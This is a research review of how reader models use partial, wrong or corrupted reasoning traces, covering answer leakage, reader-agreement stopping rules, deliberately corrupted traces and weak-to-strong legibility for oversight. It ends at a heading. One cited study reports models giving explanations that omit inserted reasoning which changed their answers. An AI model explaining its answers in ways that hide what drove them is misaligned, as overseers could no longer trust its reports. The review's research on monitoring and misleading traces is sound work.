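One prefix of the first kind comes from a problem in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile. The prefix defines a losing position as one from which both moves lead to a winning position for the opponent, and includes an instruction to work through small cases. The reader still has to find the pattern and count.

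A derivation prefix can leave much less to do. Another problem asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers with $a+b+c=300$ that also satisfy a longer equation of degree three. The prefix had already reduced the longer equation to

$$100(ab+bc+ca)-abc=2{,}000{,}000.$$

It remains to notice that, because the numbers sum to 300, this is the same as $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c)=0$, so at least one of them must be 100. There are 201 triples with $a=100$, and as many for $b$ and for $c$. That makes 603, which counts the triple (100, 100, 100) three times, so the answer is 601. The prefix contains a large part of the solution, even though the number 601 doesn't appear in it.

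The even split between the two kinds is approximate. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, and if most of the errors went in one direction, the true split could be closer to 60–40. A long prefix also tends to contain both an approach and some derivation, so the labelling model had to decide which mattered more. The labels also describe what was in the text, which may differ from what the reader used.

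Some of the 494 may not have needed the prefix at all, because the reader gets a new attempt at every cut. Suppose the reader solves a problem on one attempt in four without help. If it fails the first time, it has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in six more attempts ($1-0.75^6$), even if the trace doesn't help. Taking the majority answer from five samples at each cut makes the reader's answers steadier but doesn't remove the problem.

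In one unclear case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed a problem alone, then solved it with a prefix from GPT-OSS-20B that had only begun to discuss which digits a number base allows. It's hard to see how that prefix could have helped. Running the no-trace attempt as many times as there were cuts would show how many such successes could come from repeated attempts alone, but Cheng and colleagues report no such control.

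### Agreement as a signal to stop

If readers can often answer correctly from a partial trace, a developer could save money by stopping an expensive writer early and letting cheap readers answer. But the developer would have to decide when to stop without knowing the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues tried using agreement among readers. One rule stops at the first cut where all the readers give the same answer. A stricter rule requires the same unanimous answer at two cuts in a row. If a rule's condition is never met, the readers get the complete trace.

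These are the results with all four readers. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, relative to the writer's own score.

| Benchmark and condition | First agreement: accuracy | Trace used | Two in a row: accuracy | Trace used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, forced | −11.9 | 68% | +1.5 | 82% |
| AIME, free | −3.3 | 60% | −0.7 | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro, forced | −7.5 | 52% | −2.8 | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro, free | −2.0 | 53% | −0.7 | 56% |
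| ZebraLogic, forced | −3.8 | 86% | −0.6 | 94% |
| ZebraLogic, free | −0.2 | 81% | +0.3 | 89% |

On AIME with forced answers, stopping at the first agreement lowers the score by 11.9 points. Waiting for a second agreement raises it by 1.5 points, but that is only about four traces out of 270 and is best read as no change. With only two readers, stopping at the first agreement lowers the score by 27 points, and even the stricter rule lowers it by 5.7.

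Under free continuation, the percentages overstate the savings because they count only the writer's text and not the reasoning the readers then generate.

The losses matter for interpreting agreement in general. Four readers choosing at random from a thousand integers would almost never coincide, so when all four give the same AIME answer, something they have in common must produce it. But their agreement doesn't show that the trace has determined the answer, because the first agreement was often on a wrong one. In another AIME problem from the paper, the readers agreed several times before leakage, on answers that didn't last from one cut to the next, and all four settled on an answer only after the trace had stated it. The readers probably all mistook the same intermediate number for the result, though the experiment doesn't test this.

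Requiring agreement to last for two cuts filters out most of these cases, so most stops come after the answer has appeared in the trace. With four readers on AIME, 66.9% of first agreements came after the answer had appeared, compared with 91.7% of agreements that lasted for two cuts. With two readers, the share rose from 42.3% to 82.1%.

On AIME, the more reliable kind of agreement is mostly agreement on a number that the readers could see in the trace. It is good evidence that the trace contains the answer, but not that the readers followed the reasoning. Agreement under free continuation is more informative because most correct answers there come before the answer appears in the trace, but it also depends on each reader's own ability.

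Pal and colleagues found 66% agreement on medical calculations, but part of that may also come from intermediate values that remained in the text after the stated answers were removed.

### How good is the leakage measure?

The AIME program doesn't distinguish a number given as the answer from the same number used for something else. If the correct answer is 240 and the trace mentions 240 early on as the length of a side, the program records leakage there.

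Mathematical traces in general often mention the answer early. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, recorded where the correct answer first appears in 935 correct traces that Qwen3-8B wrote without having seen the answer. The median position was 59% of the way through, but in 13.3% of traces the answer appeared within the first 5%. On MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, 38.7% of the model's traces contained its own final answer within the first fifth. Some of those problems may be easy enough to answer almost at once. In others the answer is probably a small number such as 2, which could appear anywhere in a trace.

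*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. A language model marked each line that offered a candidate answer to the question, and human checkers accepted about 94% of 426 such marks. On the 2024 AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three writers above, produced an average of 5,814 tokens up to its first candidate and 923 afterwards, so the candidate came about 86% of the way through. For Qwen3-8B the figure was about 74%. Declared answers on AIME therefore come much later than the first mentions that Lee and colleagues found on other problems.

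If the program often dated leakage too early, some answers counted as coming after leakage would really have come before it. That would make the main AIME result for forced answers, 94.5%, too high and the one for free continuation, 88.1%, too low. So false matches can't explain why readers do so well before leakage when they are free to continue.

False matches probably aren't frequent enough to undermine the forced-answer result either. A reader has no reason to give the length of a side as its final answer, so many false matches would have put the leakage curve well ahead of the readers' accuracy. But Cheng and colleagues found that the two rose closely together.

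The program can also detect leakage later than it occurs. AIME problems often ask for a simple function of the main result, such as the remainder when $N$ is divided by 1,000. Once a trace reaches $N = 123{,}456$, the answer is plainly 456, but the program won't detect it until the trace writes 456 separately. Kang and colleagues count the line that gives $N$ as a candidate answer. Under their definition, some of the 88.1% would be reclassified as coming after leakage, as would some of the 5.5% of forced answers that seemed to come before it.

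Wide segments also make it harder to tell whether a reader copied the answer. A tenth of an average GPT-OSS-20B trace on the 2024 AIME is about 670 tokens, enough to contain both the end of a derivation and the stated answer. A forced reader that first succeeds at that cut may have copied the answer, or may have needed only the equation a few lines above it. "At or after leakage" includes both cases. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* adds text three sentences at a time, which would show more precisely where a reader first succeeds. Its ranking of writers hardly changes when the results are grouped into coarser steps of up to 20% of a trace, but we can't tell from a stable ranking whether a reader succeeded just before or just after the answer appeared.

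Tests in which a model reads its own trace suggest that copying is the more likely explanation when the trace already states an answer. Kang and colleagues cut traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at a candidate answer, closed the reasoning and had the same model give its final reply. Fewer than 0.5% of the replies differed from the candidate. That figure may be lower than for traces in general, because they had selected traces that reached the correct answer many times.

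Timing alone can't show whether the reader model copies the stated answer or uses the derivation, because the derivation is usually complete by the time the answer appears. A direct test would change the stated answer, leave the derivation intact and see which of the two the model follows.

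## Whether readers follow wrong and corrupted reasoning

Researchers can test what a reader takes from a trace by making part of the trace wrong. If a reader drops a correct answer after seeing a bad argument, the text probably caused the change. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, had models corrupt their own reasoning and gave the corrupted versions to other models. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, kept the reasoning correct and changed only the answer stated at the end.

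### Three measures with different denominators

Aggarwal and colleagues paired four writers with seven readers. The writers included two models trained for reasoning, Phi4-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-14B. The readers were general-purpose models: Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-10B, Gemma3-12B, Phi4-14B and Llama3.1-70B. The questions came from GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain arithmetic word problems, and from ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, which contain multiple-choice questions on school science and common sense.

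Each reader first answered every question without a trace. As before, $b_i$ is that answer, and $r_i$ is the reader's answer with the writer's ordinary trace. The correct answer is $a_i$, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reader's answer with a trace that the writer corrupted on instruction.

*Verifiability* is agreement with the writer, counted over all the questions. The other two measures each use only part of them:

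$$\text{Correctability}=\frac{|\{i: b_i\neq a_i,\ r_i=a_i\}|}{|\{i: b_i\neq a_i\}|},\qquad \text{Deceptiveness}=\frac{|\{i: b_i=a_i,\ \tilde r_i\neq a_i\}|}{|\{i: b_i=a_i\}|}.$$

Correctability is thus the share of the reader's own errors that an ordinary trace repairs, and Deceptiveness is the share of its own correct answers that a corrupted trace destroys. These are the averages over the 28 pairs, in per cent:

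| | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 96.6 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| Correctability | 73.2 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Deceptiveness | 49.2 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 29.9 |

On GSM8K, a corrupted trace cost the readers about half of the problems they had solved alone.

Readers are hard to compare because their denominators differ. Gemma2-2B solved only 40 of the GSM8K problems alone, while Phi4-14B solved 456. With 40 questions, a Deceptiveness near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points for any one writer, and those 40 are probably among the easiest. A strong reader leaves few errors for measuring Correctability, and they tend to be on hard questions. That may partly explain why Llama3.1-70B repaired 99.2% of its errors on GSM8K but only 45.1% on ARC.

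### What Verifiability measures

Aggarwal and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower Verifiability on the multiple-choice sets. The first is that a discussion of several plausible options may leave the choice open, whereas a calculation leads to one value. The second is that readers already know more of the multiple-choice answers, so they can rely on their own conclusions. Aggarwal and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two.

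Mistral-7B accounts for much of the gap between the arithmetic and multiple-choice sets. It matched the writers on 97% of GSM8K and 96% of SVAMP, but on only 42% of ARC and 33% of CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 20%. Every other reader matched them on at least 77% of each multiple-choice set. Without Mistral-7B, the averages on ARC and CommonsenseQA would be about 89% and 88%, and the gap would be roughly half as large.

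Verifiability also doesn't account for how often readers would match the writers' answers without a trace. On ARC, six of the seven readers got between 69% and 97% of the questions right without one. If the writers were mostly right too, a reader that ignored the trace would still have matched their answers most of the time, so the traces could have contributed very little to the average of 81.9%.

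On GSM8K, by contrast, every reader got most of the problems wrong alone, so much of the 96.6% must come from reading the trace. But the trace probably stated the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues prompt the writer to end with its answer on a line after "####", then pass the trace to the reader unchanged, and they describe no step that removes this line. A reader could therefore score close to 100% by copying the last number.

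The corrupted traces differ in that their writers were prompted to leave out the final answer. Correctability therefore measures the effect of reasoning plus a stated answer, while Deceptiveness measures the effect of reasoning alone, as far as the writers obeyed. The stated answer could explain the whole difference between 73% and 49% on GSM8K, so these figures don't show that good reasoning persuades readers more than bad reasoning does.

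The results for Falcon3-10B also seem hard to reconcile. It repaired only 48.9% of its GSM8K errors, and since it got most of the problems wrong alone, it must have stayed wrong on more than a quarter of the whole set. Yet Verifiability on GSM8K varied by only two points across readers, so Falcon3-10B's answers can have differed from the writers' on only about 5% of the problems. Mistakes by the writers are unlikely to explain the difference, because Llama3.1-70B repaired nearly all of its errors using the same writers' traces.

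The most likely explanation is that the tests required the reader to do different things. Aggarwal and colleagues describe Verifiability as recovering the writer's intended conclusion, which a reader might do without accepting that conclusion as its own answer. If so, Verifiability is closer to a test of reading comprehension, while Correctability measures how often the reader's own answer follows what it has read.

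Aggarwal and colleagues ruled out the possibility that their results depended on these old benchmarks being in the models' training data. They had Gemini 3.6 Flash write 250 new questions in the style of each set and got similar results, with Verifiability of 97.3, 98.9, 85.6 and 83.1. The other problems remain, because a reader can copy the answer to a new question just as easily, and several readers solved most of the new questions unaided.

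### The argument from shared wrong answers

Aggarwal and colleagues consider agreement on wrong answers more informative than agreement on correct ones, because two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance.

This is a good argument for arithmetic, where there are many possible wrong numbers, but a weaker one for multiple choice. On a five-option question, two models that are both wrong will give the same answer a quarter of the time even if they pick among the wrong options at random, and their picks aren't random, since most models tend to choose the more plausible wrong options.

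To establish the point, an experimenter would need to know how often the reader gives the writer's wrong answer without seeing the trace. Let $E$ be the set of questions that the writer got wrong, with $w_i$ again the writer's answer. The relevant lift is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i=w_i]-\mathbb{1}[b_i=w_i]\right).$$

Suppose a writer model gets 100 questions wrong, and a reader model given its traces repeats 70 of those errors. If the reader would have made 40 of them without the traces, the traces added only 30. Aggarwal and colleagues don't separately report how often the reader repeats the writer's wrong answers, with or without the trace, so their results don't show how many errors the traces added.

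Copying could explain even a large lift. A reader that repeats a wrong number from a "####" line has certainly used the trace, but it may not have used any of the steps. The experimenter would also have to remove that line to rule out copying from it.

Deceptiveness is a more suitable measure for this argument because it counts only questions that the reader had answered correctly without a trace. The reader's usual mistakes therefore explain few of the errors it counts. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway, and asking each question twice without a trace would show how many.

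### Why benefit depends on the reader and harm on the writer

Aggarwal and colleagues found that how much a trace helped depended most on the reader. On GSM8K, Correctability varied by 50 points across the seven readers and by six across the four writers. On every benchmark, the spread across readers was three to eight times the spread across writers. Scores from seven models will usually have a wider spread than scores from four, but not by that much.

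Size was a poor guide. Llama3.2-3B repaired 80.9% of its GSM8K errors, more than Gemma3-12B (61.9%) or Falcon3-10B.

The pattern reversed for harm, which varied roughly twice as much across writers as across readers on every benchmark. On GSM8K, deceptiveness varied by 66 points across the four writers and by 35 across the seven readers. Phi4-Reasoning's corrupted traces did the most harm on every benchmark, and DeepSeek-R1-14B's did the least.

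The researchers checked both patterns with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Much the same readers benefited most from each writer's traces (τ = 0.67), but the ranking of writers by how much they helped differed greatly from reader to reader (0.13). For harm, the ranking of writers by how much they misled was similar across readers (0.60), while the ranking of readers by vulnerability changed more from writer to writer (0.26).

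The finding about harm needs qualifying because DeepSeek-R1 often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct trace. Readers that followed such a trace kept their correct answers, which lowered DeepSeek-R1's Deceptiveness. When it does comply, its traces may be just as misleading as those of other models. Deceptiveness therefore partly reflects how often a writer complies, as Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting the measure to corrupted traces would show how much of the difference between writers remains.

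Annotators examined a sample of the corrupted traces and judged 24.5% of those they agreed on to be incoherent. A reader may therefore lose a correct answer either because it followed a plausible bad argument or because incoherent text confused it. Deceptiveness counts both cases. To separate them, one could record the wrong answer each trace was meant to imply and count only the readers that gave it.

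Phi4-14B resisted corrupted traces better than any other reader on all four benchmarks, including Llama3.1-70B, which is five times its size. On the newly written questions, however, it had no resistance to traces from Phi4-Reasoning, which Microsoft built by further training Phi-4. Their shared lineage may explain this, or Phi4-Reasoning's traces may have misled all the readers.

### When the last line contradicts the steps

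Garcia's experiment shows how much a final answer line can matter. He took worked solutions from GSM8K, which end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24", and gave them to models under three conditions:

- The *standard* chain had correct steps and the correct answer line.
- The *conflicting* chain had the same correct steps, but the last line gave a wrong number, usually a small alteration of the right one.
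- In the *question-only* condition, the model got no chain.

A model that works from the steps should still give the right answer on the conflicting chains. The table gives results in per cent, and "Followed" is the share of conflicting chains on which the model gave the wrong number from the last line.

| Reader | Standard: correct | Conflicting: correct | Conflicting: followed | Question only: correct |
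|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 | 6 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33 | 0 | 47 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99 | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 | 7.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 39 | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 | 30 |

The smaller models mostly followed the answer line at the end, even though the steps above it led to a different number. They could use the steps. When Garcia deleted the answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B got 58% of 200 problems right, against 6% from the question alone. When the answer line was wrong and strongly worded, the same model followed it 87% of the time.

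The table mixes two versions of the test, which exaggerates how neatly the effect falls with size. The results for Phi-4, Qwen 2.5-32B and the DeepSeek model come from a version with a weaker final line. On that version, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time rather than 100%, and Qwen 2.5-14B did so 6% of the time. The decline from 7B to 32B within the Qwen 2.5 family is still steep.

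The 100% also depends on how Garcia scored minus signs. Qwen 2.5-7B often wrote −260 where the line had 260, and he counted this as following. Under exact matching, the rate drops to 30%. The model's accuracy on the conflicting chains is zero by either method, so the wrong line still kept it from the right answer.

Position mattered as well as content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the chain to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. In another run, with a neutral sentence at the end, the model gave none of the planted wrong answers in 100 trials. The model seems to give extra weight to an answer placed just before its reply.

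Garcia tested whether a model sticks more firmly to its own reasoning than to someone else's solution. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote chains for 300 problems, and Garcia kept the 147 that reached the right answer and put a wrong answer line after the model's steps. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the benchmark's solutions, a difference that chance could easily produce. Having written the steps itself did not protect the model from the wrong line, though Garcia tested only one small model this way.

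Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, doesn't explain the behaviour either. The version of Qwen 2.5-7B without this training followed the weaker wrong line 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the tuned version.

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B on 300 problems per cell:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
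|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

When the last line was correct, nearly all the chains with corrupted steps still led to the right answer. The table supports Garcia's conclusion that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. But his summary says the steps change accuracy by only one to five points, which is true only when the answer line is correct. When the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model did use the steps on a substantial minority of problems. This is hard to see when the answer line is correct, because the steps can then add almost nothing.

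### Corruption experiments after the answer-line result

Many researchers judge which parts of a trace matter by corrupting one part and measuring how much accuracy falls. Garcia did this with Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the first, middle or last third of each GSM8K solution. Accuracy was 97% with intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third did not change it, but corrupting the last third lowered it to 21%.

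The 76-point loss from corrupting the last third was mostly due to the answer line in that third, not the last reasoning steps. When Garcia replaced that line with a neutral sentence, corrupting the last third caused a loss of only 4 points, and the largest loss, 6 points, came from corrupting the middle.

The model got 6% right with no chain, but still got about 90% right with a third of the chain corrupted. The question and the other two thirds were apparently enough for it to reach the right answer in most cases. A small loss from corrupting one part therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the chain.

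Garcia recommends that every such study compare accuracy with and without the chain, record where the answer is stated, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn. He also argues that the problem may affect published results, and he presents his experiment as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' method on his own data and models. Their test with inserted mistakes is less affected by the problem than this suggests, because they had the model rewrite the rest of the chain after the mistake, which removed the original answer line.

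The finding is directly relevant to the clean traces in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, which end in an answer line. Five of the seven readers there have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, a range in which Garcia found that a wrong last line could mislead models, though less often at the upper end. Mistral-7B, which is in both studies, followed a wrong last line 98% of the time in Garcia's, so the answer line alone is enough to explain its 97% Verifiability on GSM8K in Aggarwal and colleagues'. If the corrupted traces did omit the answer, they avoid this problem, and their effect on readers is better evidence that the reasoning itself can change an answer.

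*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more careful way to build such traces. GPT-5 first cuts off a correct trace before any comment that gives away the conclusion. It then makes small edits, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, so that the text implies the opposite answer without stating it. The edited trace keeps the original's length and style, which should reduce the number of incoherent traces.

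### Readers trained to reason

Aggarwal and colleagues tested no readers trained for reasoning and call this the obvious gap. Garcia's conflicting-answer test included some. The 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was as easy to mislead as the ordinary 7B models, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which can also reason before they answer, followed the wrong reasoning 73% and 48% of the time. However, these models are fairly small, and other experiments had more mixed results.

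*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports inserting short pieces of invented reasoning into the traces of three large reasoning models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the models' answers. When the researchers asked the models to explain the changes, more than 90% of the explanations for the most extreme hints did not mention the inserted text.

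Models don't always follow corrupted reasoning. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini put errors into the traces of eleven frontier models by altering arithmetic, reversing a logical step, swapping a fact or deleting a step. In roughly a fifth of trials the answer stayed the same, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Saffarini takes this as a sign that the answer did not depend on the trace.

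An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the error and corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often gave the right final answer after a corrupted trace, but they might have ignored the trace and solved the problem afresh. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted trace. The models, especially the larger ones, still sometimes reached the right answer. They must have got it from the trace, presumably by using the parts that remained sound.

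A model has more room to correct a corrupted trace when it can continue reasoning freely. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes starting a model's reasoning with a bad thought, then letting the model continue so that it has a chance to reject it. Forcing an immediate answer removes that chance, so errors on forced answers may overstate how often a corrupted trace would mislead the same model if it could keep reasoning.

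## Ranking writers by how well small models can use their traces

Aggarwal and colleagues found that how much a trace helps depends mainly on the model reading it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, kept the readers fixed and ranked the models that wrote the traces. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models and gave increasingly long portions of each to two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. Their practical concern is oversight, since cheap models can check the work of expensive ones only if they can follow the reasoning.

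### Why weak readers are the stricter test

A strong reader can fill in steps missing from a trace, as with the terse "Familiar triple" trace for the triangle with legs of 35 and 84. Success by a weak reader is better evidence that the trace includes the steps, because a weak reader needs them written out.

When given no trace, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B each got about 21% of the mathematics problems right and did little better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

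Roytburg and colleagues also tried stronger readers, and the differences between writers shrank. On 151 mathematics problems, Phi-3-Mini's average score ranged from 0.49 with the least helpful writer to 0.75 with the most helpful. Qwen3-4B, which can reason before it answers, scored between 0.83 and 0.98 on the same problems. It could solve so many of them on its own that it mattered less which writer's trace it had.

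### The transfer-utility curve

The problems came from MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (1,598 logic questions from the American law school admission test). The researchers cut each trace after every third sentence and placed the text up to each cut at the start of the reader's reply. The reader could then continue freely for up to 1,024 tokens. If it gave no answer, the researchers added a cue to force one.

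They used only traces that had reached the correct answer, which means that accuracy and agreement with the writer are the same thing here.

Traces differ in length, so the researchers expressed each cut as a percentage of the trace and grouped the cuts into 50 bins, each 2% wide. Let $\mu(x)$ be the reader's accuracy when it has the first $x$% of a trace, averaged over the writer's traces and then over the two readers. Plotted against $x$, this is the *transfer-utility curve*. Its first summary, *first-order transfer utility*, is the average height of the curve over the set of bins $X$:

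$$\text{FOTU}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x).$$

The second summary measures how widely the moments of first success are spread. Let $h(x)$ be the share of traces on which a reader is first correct in bin $x$, leaving out traces on which it never is. *Second-order transfer utility* is the entropy of that distribution, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then averaged over readers:

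$$\text{SOTU}=\frac{-\sum_{x\in X}h(x)\log h(x)}{\log|X|}.$$

Take an invented trace of five sentences for the 35-84 triangle, with a cut after each:

1. Both legs are multiples of 7.
2. They are 7 × 5 and 7 × 12.
3. So the third side is 7 × 13 = 91.
4. Add 35, 84 and 91.
5. The perimeter is 210.

Suppose a weak reader fails after the first two sentences and succeeds from the third on. Its average over the five cuts is 3/5, or 0.6. A single trace has only one moment of first success, so the second measure needs several traces. Here are that trace and three more from the same writer, with 1 for a correct answer:

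| Trace | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average | First correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Curve | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | **0.45** | |

First-order utility is 0.45. First successes are split evenly among four of the five bins, so second-order utility is $\log 4/\log 5$, or 0.86.

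A writer that opened every trace with the answer would score a perfect 1 on the first measure, since a reader could copy the answer at every cut. It would score 0 on the second, because the reader's first success would always fall in the same bin. Roytburg and colleagues included the second measure partly to detect such writers.

### The ranking

These are averages over the three problem sets, calculated from the paper's scores. All columns except length are percentages. The last column repeats the first-order measure using only portions of text in which a detector found no stated answer.

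| Writer | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | First-order | Second-order | First-order, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 2,141 | 43.6 | 76.2 | 39.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 | 71.7 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 | 68.5 | 52.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 3,099 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 3,747 | 47.8 | 68.4 | 45.7 |
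| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 | 85.6 | 40.7 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 3,372 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 696 | 44.0 | 90.0 | 41.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 3,783 | 52.5 | 71.4 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 686 | 45.1 | 89.7 | 43.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B is first in accuracy and 11th in first-order utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking is third in accuracy and first in utility.

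According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest. The two GPT-OSS models fit the claim about performance, but the next two most accurate writers, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, rank first and third in utility. Magistral-Small ranks last in utility but seventh in accuracy. The claim about efficiency is better supported, since the four writers with the shortest traces rank 7th, 8th, 11th and 12th in utility.

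Roytburg and colleagues support the claim about performance with a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). But that correlation pools 36 results, one for each writer on each problem set, so it mixes differences between writers with differences between problem sets. The differences between problem sets are enough to produce a negative correlation, because the writers were far more accurate on MATH than on GPQA, while the readers scored higher on GPQA, where they could also guess among four options.

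The correlation calculated from the paper's scores is −0.25 within MATH, −0.13 within GPQA, −0.06 within LSAT, and −0.17 for the averages in the table. With 12 writers, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The paper gives a narrow confidence interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, but it comes from resampling traces from the same 12 writers, so it doesn't account for how the result might change with other models.

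The second-order measure has a different problem, which is that its correlation with trace length is −0.91. The spacing of the cuts may be the reason. In a trace of 300 sentences, the first cut comes at 1%, so all the questions a reader can answer almost at once land in the first bin. In traces of 15 to 30 sentences, the first cut comes between 10% and 20%, which spreads the same early successes over several bins. The high scores of the two Gemma models may therefore have little to do with how they distribute information.

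### Stated answers

On all three sets, the median trace first stated its answer 87% to 89% of the way through. Much of the curve therefore doesn't reflect copying, unlike the forced answers on AIME, but a writer that states its answer early still has an advantage.

When the researchers dropped every portion that contained a stated answer, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.84. The correlation was lowest on GPQA, at 0.61. Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT, while OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three. Kimi-K2 probably tends to state an answer and then go over it again, which gives a small model many chances to copy the answer.

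The correction moves the two GPT-OSS models to the bottom of the table and changes the correlation between average accuracy and average utility from −0.17 to −0.37. With 12 writers, chance could still produce a correlation of that size, but the abstract's claim looks more plausible once the stated answers are removed. The detector missed about a quarter of the sentences that committed to the answer in a hand-labelled sample from MATH.

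Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether copying explained the ranking by giving readers traces that had reached a wrong answer. If writers ranked highly because their answers were easy to copy, their wrong traces should have misled readers most, and the ranking should have reversed. Readers' accuracy fell by 33 points on average, but the ranking stayed similar, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81.

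This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers failed on different problems. QwQ-32B ranked first on wrong traces on MATH, but it failed on 60% of the problems there, while no other writer failed on more than 21%. Its failures must therefore include many problems that the other writers solved.

### Length and the choice of problems

Half of an average OpenReasoning-32B trace is about 2,900 tokens, while half of a Gemma-3-12B trace is about 340. Showing the reader the same percentage of each trace therefore gives it far more text from some writers than from others. The correlation between length and first-order utility is 0.83 on both MATH and GPQA and 0.69 on LSAT.

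The researchers removed the part of each score that length could predict and compared the adjusted ranking with the original. The headline correlation, 0.73, again pools the three sets. The correlation is 0.80 on LSAT but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, so much of the ranking on those two sets follows length. It's hard to say how much of this is a flaw, because writing out a step takes words, and adjusting for length therefore also removes some of the thoroughness that the test is supposed to detect.

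It also matters which problems the scores cover, and the paper describes this in two ways. In the set-up, it restricts the test to the 1,761 problems that all 12 writers solved, which would give about 21,000 traces. Elsewhere, it says the procedure includes every problem that the particular writer solved, and its analysis of stated answers covers 63,531 traces, about the total number of correct traces.

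If the restriction applied, the comparison was fair but covered only easy problems, since QwQ-32B solved just 40% of MATH and OpenReasoning-32B 29% of GPQA. If it didn't apply, less accurate writers had an advantage even if all the traces were equally clear, because their scores came from easier questions. On GPQA, OpenReasoning-32B's score would come from the 29% of questions it solved, and GPT-OSS-120B's from the 70% it solved, which would include harder ones.

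The accuracy figures also depend on a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. OpenReasoning-32B's traces on GPQA averaged 6,816 tokens, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. The limit may also explain QwQ-32B's odd result on MATH.

### Other readers

The ranking of writers changed little from one reader to another. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B correlated at 0.80 on MATH, 0.96 on GPQA and 0.93 on LSAT. Rankings from stronger readers, including Llama-3.3-70B, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93.

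Sharing a model family with the reader did affect writers' scores. Switching the reader from Phi-3-Mini to Qwen2.5-14B raised scores on the MATH sample by 33 points for the four writers built on Qwen models and by 24 points for the other eight. The four moved up two places on average. On GPQA, they gained about 4 points more than the others and moved up one place on average. Some of the difference in gains may be a ceiling effect, because some of the other eight already scored near the top and had less room to improve.

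### Does the ranking predict how well a weak model can check a trace?

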